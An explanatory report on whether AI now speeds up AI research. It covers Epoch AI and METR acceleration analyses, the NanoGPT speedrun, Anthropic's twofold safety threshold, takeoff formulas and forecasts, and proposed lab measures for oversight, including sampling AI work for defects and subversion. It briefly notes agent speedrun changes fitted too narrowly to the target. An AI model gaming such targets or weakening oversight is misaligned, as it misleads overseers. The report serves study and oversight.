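AI capabilities have begun to improve faster, but the clearest acceleration began before AI could have done much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

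Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit past data well without capturing the underlying trend, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

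The first three measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the measures nearly as well, so it isn't clear from the data whether progress switched once to a faster pace or is still speeding up. A new training method should produce a single switch, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the curve steeper and steeper.

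The term "reasoning models" also covers several changes that labs made within a few months, including doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power for each answer. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on that kind of task. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models to compare against. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

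Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and even in early 2025 AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. AI help therefore can't explain much of this acceleration. People found a better way to train models, and progress on several measures sped up by a factor of two or three. To show that AI is now accelerating research, one would have to show progress faster than the trend since 2024.

### Discoveries outside the labs

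In August 2026, METR researchers looked for AI's effect in public records of discovery. They plotted every series they could find and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and the researchers expect it still contains some mistakes.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* found the sharpest change in software vulnerabilities:

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
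|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 |

As with merged code, the number of vulnerabilities has grown faster than their importance. Severe vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose 10%.

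METR's researchers saw some acceleration in mathematics but found it hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but that is little indication of their quality. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions. The researchers called this weak evidence.

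The list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is much longer and shows a clearer rise in solutions in 2026, many of them credited to AI. But the solutions are hard to date, and they had already become more frequent in 2024, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

None of this is AI research, though, and people can confirm a proof or a security flaw without a training run. Still, the vulnerability counts suggest that discovery can speed up enormously in a field where results are easy to check and AI is good enough at the work.

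Optimization, which means making a program faster or more efficient, is closer to what AI researchers do. METR's researchers found no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimization series they examined. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. The lack of acceleration puzzled the researchers because many reports had described AI finding optimizations. Part of the explanation may be that a large gain in one part of a system can have a small overall effect. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

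Labs also keep many of their efficiency gains secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with developing frontier models, so outsiders may be less able than the company's staff to use AI for this work. A public record that shows no acceleration is therefore only weak evidence about what is happening inside a lab.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a public record of the research that labs do on training methods. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it predicts held-out text to a fixed standard, and the fastest training time wins. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 33-fold speed-up. One of the ideas behind these records, a training algorithm called Muon, has since been used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

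Most of the early records came from applying known techniques. Progress then became harder, and since January 2025 each 1% gain has taken about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That estimate is based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's reading of the code. It leaves out much of the time people spent thinking about or discussing ideas, so the real cost is probably higher.

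The effort per 1% gain stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. AI could still have reduced the effort, because the remaining ideas may have become harder to find at the same time. The language model also estimated how long a person would need to make each change, so its estimates can't show whether the contributor used AI. The dates of the records don't settle the question either. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been regular since September, and METR's researchers think it conceivable that contributors were using AI without saying so.

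By August 2026, the contest's history listed five contributions credited to AI agents, which made up a fairly small share of the total speed-up. One agent noticed that the code had silently ignored one of its settings for months, which the human contributors had missed.

Tests suggest that agents working alone could make real but small improvements in the first half of 2026. In one test, six models started from a record set in March, with budgets of up to $10,000 each for tokens and chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when researchers remeasured it. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which is as much as one or two typical human records. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains, because some changes were fitted too narrowly to the exact target.

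At the human rate, a gain of 1% to 1.5% would cost about $2,500 to $3,750 in labor. The agents were therefore poor value over the full budget, though most of the money went to chips, which the agents probably used inefficiently.

Agents have beaten the human record on a separate track of the contest. This track counts training steps instead of time and restricts what contestants can change. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. This 2% improvement took about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost $35,000 even at $2.50 an hour. The price mattered less to Prime Intellect because the chips would otherwise have been idle.

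These results suggest that agents were adding to algorithmic research without transforming it. But labs now have much stronger models, and a contest that uses a tiny model leaves out most of what makes frontier training difficult. Agents working alone may also be less useful than agents working with a good researcher.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy gives the company a reason to measure its own acceleration. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model would count as able to automate research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's automation of research could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model met neither condition, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

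The company had reason to hesitate because its models' scores had started rising faster. The company combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into an index called the AECI, modeled on Epoch AI's index. To look for acceleration, it fits one straight line to the scores of its best models from before a chosen date and another to those from after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If the index rose 12 points a year before that date and 24 points a year after it, the ratio is two.

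Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide because only a handful of models determine the lines and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Before that model, the index rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it.

Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that AI hadn't caused the jump. The most direct was that it had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. It couldn't publish the details. The interviews are good evidence about who had the key ideas, but weaker evidence about whether AI sped up the rest of the work. AI could have saved many people a few hours a week on debugging and experiments, so that the same ideas reached a finished model sooner, and someone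 interviewed about one breakthrough might not mention that.

Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. This too is mainly evidence against AI making breakthroughs alone. On the question of pace, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would less than double overall progress.

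Finally, Anthropic pointed out that earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so even if AI had caused the acceleration, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing." Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, replied that this reasoning seems backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. He considered this a fairly minor flaw, but it matters for anyone who wants an early warning. The past slope can't measure the newest model's effect, and if AI caused the slope, the slope is more likely to understate that effect than to exaggerate it.

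### From less than two to about two

In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold either. Its public risk report in August still put the speed-up below twofold, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report as less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below twofold, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

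METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends". That isn't very reassuring if the current trend is close to a doubling.

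METR's own assessment followed in November, based on internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The arrival of reasoning models can't easily explain the speedup, because the earlier period already includes about a year of them.

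Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes.

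METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in speed, and AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for an 80% share to mean that AI alone had doubled the pace.

Whether this crosses the threshold depends on the wording. In April, Anthropic said that only acceleration caused by AI counted, so 1.7 would fall short. Cotra summarizes the revised July policy as requiring overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. An overall figure of 1.9 almost meets that, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its filing to go public, the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,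 used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for his criticism of how Anthropic's November system card treats the subject.

### What else bends the curve

The 80% is a guess that METR itself considers substantially uncertain. Shortly after Mythos Preview came out, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four explanations for the model's jump. It could have been a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it couldn't repeat. Models could have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that make further progress on long tasks easier. Or AI could have made the researchers much faster.

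Todd found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was a much larger model. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above the old trend. If better methods had caused the whole jump, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited from them too.

Both explanations are weaker now. A fluke should have faded as more models came out, yet METR still found a faster trend six months later. It was also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

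The remaining difficulty is to distinguish AI help from methods that people found themselves. Suppose a lab's index used to rise 12 points a year, 4 from larger training runs and 8 from better methods, and now rises 24. The whole increase might come from larger training runs, which would now add 16 points while methods still added 8. To check, the lab could train models of the same size, with the same computing power, using its best methods from each quarter. Any improvement between those models must come from the methods. The test would miss methods that help only in very large runs, but it should show whether methods now add 8 points a year or 20.

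The extra 12 points could have come from one excellent idea, as seems to have happened with reasoning models, or from agents helping researchers test many ordinary ideas sooner. The gains would look the same in both cases.

To separate those causes, a lab would need to compare researchers with different amounts of AI help. When a stronger internal model is ready, the lab could give it to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a couple of months before the rest. It would then compare how much each group's improvements reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Teams share code and ideas, so the second group would benefit too, and the comparison would probably understate the effect. Two months is also short for research, so the lab would have to count improvements when they succeed in experiments rather than when they appear in a finished model.

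A lab competing with others has little reason to run an experiment that withholds its best model from half its researchers. Without such an experiment, the timing of progress offers a weaker test. If AI is the main cause, progress should speed up again a few months after each large improvement in the agents that researchers use. A single new training method would instead change the pace once, followed by a steady trend.

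## How can the signals be combined into an estimate of takeoff speed?

Without a randomized rollout, forecasters have to work from indirect signals. They first convert researcher uplift into a speed-up of AI progress, then estimate how that speed-up will grow as models improve. The first step takes two short formulas, but the second is much harder because two labs with the same speed-up today could have very different takeoffs.

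### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt gives a simple conversion in the Redwood Research post about Mythos Preview. He assumes that if a lab's staff worked *X* times as fast and also had *X* times as much computing power for experiments, its research would go *X* times as fast. He then estimates how much each of the two contributes:

algorithmic progress multiplier = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in experiment compute^0.45

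To isolate AI's contribution, he holds experiment compute constant, so the second factor is 1. If staff work twice as fast, research goes about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55).

Larger training runs also improve models, and faster researchers don't make those runs grow any faster. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger runs, so

overall progress multiplier = 2/3 × algorithmic progress multiplier + 1/3.

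| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress multiplier | Overall progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's best guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Eight times as much code, 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Eight times as much code, as good as the old | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's fourfold poll, taken literally | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

The highest uplift in the table is 2.6 times the lowest, but the highest overall multiplier is only 1.5 times the lowest. People who disagree strongly about how much AI helps staff may therefore disagree much less about how fast models are improving.

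The exponents are guesses, though, and Greenblatt also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an uplift of 2.83, an exponent of 0.3 gives an overall multiplier of 1.24, and 0.7 gives 1.71. That range is almost as wide as the one in the table, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave a lot of uncertainty about progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate how well labor and experiment compute substitute for each other in AI research. Greenblatt trusts his formula only while both inputs grow less than about thirtyfold.

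The conversion also works in reverse, from overall progress to researcher uplift. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR's November estimates imply that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Using Greenblatt's constants, that requires algorithmic progress to be 2.05 times as fast and researcher uplift to be about 3.7.

An uplift of 3.7 is well above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, but the two aren't far apart once you account for their dates. Kwa notes that if the eightfold figure describes roughly the first half of the second quarter, the trend would put code output at more than ten times its old level by the end of June. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, his simple formula would give an uplift of √(10 × 1.3), or 3.6. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old. If the new code is 1.83 times as wordy,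 the uplift is only 2.7 and the overall multiplier about 1.5.

METR's estimate is too imprecise to show which is right. Its plausible range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so if AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, researcher uplift could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.

### How much uplift would double progress

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning sign, but estimates of how much uplift would produce that doubling differ by more than a factor of ten.

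| What doubles | Whose estimate | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Greenblatt's constants | About 3.5 |
| Overall progress | Greenblatt's constants | About 5.3 |
| Overall progress | AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt reads it | About 8 |
| Overall progress | Anthropic, April 2026 | Ten times what it observed, or about 40 if it observed 4 |

The first two rows use the same formula for different targets. If a third of overall progress continues at the old pace, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to become 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3.

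The rest of the gap could come mostly from the labor exponent. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and an uplift of 21 with an exponent of 0.3. An exponent of 0.44 would give the 8 in the third row. The 5.3 would also rise, to 7.4, if algorithms accounted for half of progress instead of two thirds. Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with somewhat different constants, so a difference between 5.3 and 8 isn't surprising.

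Anthropic's figure is harder to explain. For an uplift of 40 to only just double progress, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. But perhaps the true uplift was about 1.55 when staff reported 4. Ten times that is 15.5, and doubling progress at that uplift implies an exponent of 0.33, within his range. Greenblatt suggests a similar explanation: Anthropic may have meant that progress would double when the answers to its survey reached 40. He asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it in private.

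Measuring AI's contribution with experiment compute held constant also means that a lab's total research input can far more than double before AI alone has doubled it. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.52, research input would be 5.1 times its old level (8^0.45 × 3.52^0.55), with AI supplying only a factor of two and compute the rest. He wrote in July 2026 that uplift could reach about that level in the next year or so.

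### Why today's multiplier is not takeoff speed

A 5.1-fold increase in research input doesn't speed up progress 5.1-fold for long, because improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that labs' research effort, which combines people and experiment compute, has roughly tripled each year. Over the same period, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so reaching a given level of ability took about a third as much training compute as the year before. In their model, labs had to keep tripling their effort each year to maintain that pace.

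A one-time speed-up has a limited effect, so a takeoff requires AI's contribution to keep growing. Suppose AI doubles a lab's research effort and then never gets any more useful. The lab speeds up at first, but gradually returns to its old rate as it uses up the easier improvements. In the long run, its algorithms are twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which puts the lab about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule.

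Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the initial speed-up as one of three key parameters. Its model starts when AI has automated AI research and holds experiment compute fixed, so any further acceleration must come from AI improving AI software.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways uplift can grow: AI can do a larger share of research tasks (capability), or it can produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks it already does (efficiency). By Amdahl's law, making agents more efficient helps less and less while people still do part of the work. If agents learn to do more of the tasks, the limit on the total speedup rises. A lab that tracks only total agent output can't tell which kind of growth is happening.

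### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster even though the lab gets no more people or chips. It multiplies the strengths of three links:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. For the third link, by one estimate, a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (an increase of 1 in the natural log). Nobody has measured the second link, the effect of capability on research effort, well. For the product of the three to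 exceed 1, the second link must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must add more than about 15% to research effort.

Suppose a lab makes its algorithms 10% more efficient, and its next model scores about 0.6 points higher. Because improvements are now harder to find, the lab needs 10% more research effort to keep up its pace. If each point adds 15% to research effort, the better model supplies almost exactly that much. If each point adds 20%, the model supplies more than enough, and the next improvement comes sooner. If each point adds only 9%, the model supplies about 5.5%, and progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips.

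The 9% is the paper's rough estimate of how much uplift has grown per point since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' speed was not clearly above zero. If uplift rose from 1 to the 4 in Anthropic's poll over 16 points, it grew by 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4 is very likely too high. It also measures only how much faster staff work, which is one part of research effort. Applying Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would reduce the 9% to about 5%.

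The 15% threshold is itself uncertain, so the margin below it may be smaller than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering all stages of training, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%. The original 9% would exceed that threshold, but the reduced 5% would not.

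The 15% threshold could also be too low. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that makes research effort grow faster than the old tripling, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

The 9% is also an average, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain part of their model is the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They conclude that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

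### Acceleration that stalls

Meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose a training run has two stages that each cost $50 million, and agents can make only the second cheaper. Halving the cost of that stage lowers the total from $100 million to $75 million, and halving it again lowers the total to $62.5 million. The total can never fall below $50 million, however good the agents get at the second stage. An observer who saw only the first few gains could mistake them for the start of a takeoff.

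Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. If code uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect engineering can only double its speed. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements at first, but their gains nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run.

Money can restart a stalled research loop because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips for experiments and training. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines this economic loop with feedback between research areas. Its general condition shows that the loops together can produce explosive growth by offsetting the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The economic loop is slower because companies have to earn or raise the money and then build data centers.

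### Forecasts from uplift and time horizons

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, simulates these feedbacks in detail to predict when AI will reach several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model measures takeoff speed as the time from that point to much stronger systems, such as an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

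The model originally used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an Automated Coder must be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains why this was a weak basis. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last.

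In August they added a method based on coding uplift, which they now prefer. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing the first two numbers gives these waiting times:

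| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound) | 31 months | 44 months | 71 months |
| 1.75 (Greenblatt's April estimate for research engineering) | 16 months | 23 months | 37 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |

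In the middle column, the wait is ten months shorter if uplift is 4 rather than 1.75. At an uplift of 2, the wait is 19 months shorter if the extra speed doubles every 3.5 months rather than every 8. The trend in uplift can therefore matter more than its present level, but it is harder to measure.

The AI Futures Project estimated the trend from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. Taken literally, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. Adjusting for the fact that Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The comparison is rough because the 1.25x figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean for a different group.

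The forecasters argue that overstatement in the surveys doesn't distort the trend much unless it has grown a lot. It probably has grown, because the more AI speeds up individual tasks, the more task substitution inflates people's answers. If the true uplifts were 1.2 and 2, for example, the same method would give a doubling time of about 5.4 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower than the surveys suggest.

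These numbers also allow a rough comparison with the feedback condition. The project assumes that Epoch AI's index rises by 15 points a year, or about six points every five months. If the extra speed doubles over that interval, uplift can at most double, or grow by about 12% per index point. As uplift goes from 2 to 3, it grows by only 7% per point. On this simple trend, coding uplift would therefore never reach the 15% threshold. A fast takeoff has to come from things the trend leaves out. The full model includes improvements in AI's research taste, and its doubling times shorten as coding approaches full automation.

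One reader of the August update objected to extrapolating uplift at all, arguing that however much faster AI makes programmers, a company can't fire them until AI can do the work without them. Someone replied in the comments that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair indicator of how much remains. The objection has some force, because uplift could be very high while people are still needed for one small task that only they can do, though the lab would already be moving very fast by then.

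The AI Futures Project also corrected an omission that had made its simulated takeoffs too fast. A lab has to train a new model before it benefits from better training methods, and the earlier version left out this training time. Halstead suspects that other similar delays are still missing, and gives a 25% chance that the takeoff from an Automated Coder to top-expert AI must take at least six months.

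The forecasts have moved a lot in a year. When AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, it predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that Lifland and colleagues place five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*. In August they had judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of that scenario's pace.

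| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts and superforecasters | 20% and 8% chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 |
| February 2026 | Kwa | AI automates over 99% of AI research in late 2032 (median) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (median) |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor |
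| August 2026 | AI Futures Project, uplift method | Automated Coder in October 2027 (median), with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the AI Futures Project's update | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

The last milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. The project's recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

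METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's model, which has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa objected that the larger model was far too sensitive to time horizons. One parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kwa's model, the share of research that AI automates follows an S-shaped curve as algorithms and training compute improve, so he doesn't have to choose a time horizon at which automation is complete. The model predicts that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

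Kwa's date of late 2032 is the latest in the table, but he published it before Anthropic reported its eightfold rise in code and before METR's November estimate. His forecast is better evidence of how much forecasts depend on a model's structure than of what a similar model would predict now.

The November forecast depends heavily on one new estimate. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. If Anthropic's total acceleration were 1.3, the low end of what METR finds plausible, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, close to what Greenblatt expected in the spring. Most of the reason for the change in the forecast would then disappear.

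### Signals that share errors

By August the AI Futures Project had three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive: time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that fit their existing views. The revenue method also extrapolates from the same capabilities index as the rest of the model. One reader trusted revenue least, because sales can grow through wider adoption or generous financing even if models don't improve.

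Task substitution alone can raise the number of lines of code, merged pull requests and the uplift that staff report in polls. Agreement between these three internal engineering measures is therefore weak evidence that research is going faster.

A standard formula shows how much the agreement is worth. If *n* signals are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

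*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent signals. With a correlation of 0.7, lines, pull requests and polls are worth 1.25 signals instead of three. Adding seven more of the same kind would raise this only to 1.37.

Suppose that lines of code, pull requests and polls each convert to an estimate that AI makes overall progress 1.33 times as fast, and that each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.2. Suppose also that METR's estimate from model capabilities, which is 1.7, is typically off by a factor of 1.3. A forecaster can combine the four estimates by averaging their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

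| How the forecaster treats lines, pull requests and polls | Weight on METR's estimate | Combined estimate | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As three independent signals | 14% | 1.38 | 1.25 to 1.52 |
| As 1.25 signals, because their errors overlap | 28% | 1.42 | 1.24 to 1.64 |

The central estimate hardly moves, but the range widens by about 50%, mostly at the top, the end that matters most for a takeoff forecast.

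The correlation of 0.7 and the typical errors are assumptions. Averaging can't remove an error that pushes every signal in the same direction, so a forecaster should correct for task substitution and wordy code before combining the signals. METR's estimate isn't fully independent of the other signals. Its measure of how fast capabilities are rising doesn't depend on how much code people write, but its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration could be partly based on the same staff impressions that shape the polls.

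Someone combining signals can also easily count one twice without noticing. Kokotajlo arrived at his coding uplift of 2 by weighing METR's trial, Anthropic's poll and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labor as a whole. Averaging Kokotajlo's figure with the poll and Greenblatt's estimate gives those two sources extra weight.

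## What should labs record and publish?

Staff polls and code counts share many of the same errors, so a lab also needs records whose errors have different causes. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how much research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the work. Some require new experiments or surveys, but others use data that companies mostly already have.

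### Spending, time and decisions

One of the easiest measures to calculate is capital's share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If agents take over work that people used to do, a lab's spending on computing power should rise relative to its spending on staff. Counts of code don't include what the work cost. A lab's accountants already track both kinds of spending, but computing power's share of the total can change for other reasons, as in this invented example (in billions of dollars).

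| What changes | Compute | Staff and other costs | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| The lab runs more agents | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| The lab does a larger training run | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Chip prices rise by a quarter | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| The lab runs more agents and pays researchers more | 10 | 2.5 | 80% |

The last row is quite plausible. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more useful. If labs then raise pay to compete for researchers, the capital share could stay level while agents take over much of the work.

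To distinguish automation from business growth, a lab can record how much of its computing power goes to training, experiments, internal agents and customers. If internal agents' share grows faster than customers' share, automation is the more likely explanation. Labs already track compute closely, so they would mainly need to label each job's purpose. The measure can still mislead, because a more efficient model may do the same work with less compute.

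Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that uses AI to classify the activity on their screens, such as debugging, designing experiments or reviewing an agent's output. These records would show whether the hours that agents save go into new research or into checking the agents. They would also show what share of their time researchers now spend coding, which would help refine Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift.

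The software would miss work done away from the computer, such as a problem solved on the walk home, and it can't measure mental effort. An hour checking an agent's code may be more tiring than an hour writing code. Staff may also object to having their screens watched. Recording only broad categories and team totals would reduce that problem, but the data would be less detailed.

Neither time nor tokens show who makes the important decisions, so Chan and colleagues would survey the people who approve training runs, divide compute between teams or release models. Respondents would say, among other things, whether AI generated the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without much change. A lab could attach the survey to its approval forms. The answers would be subjective, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

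Chan and colleagues warn that AI might do most research tasks while the lab still waits for people to set the research direction. Automating that last step could speed up research dramatically but barely change most of the measures.

A list of what AI may do without human approval, such as starting a training run or changing production code, would give some warning that AI research is being automated. The list takes little work to compile, but it could mislead if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

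### Defects and subversion

A lab can also speed up by checking its work less. To detect this, Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling AI-generated pull requests, data analyses and training-run logs, and recording any defects, when people found them and how much human review each item had received. If defects become more common at the same level of review, the lab needs more oversight. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but researchers can disagree about whether an analysis is wrong, and an error may take months to surface.

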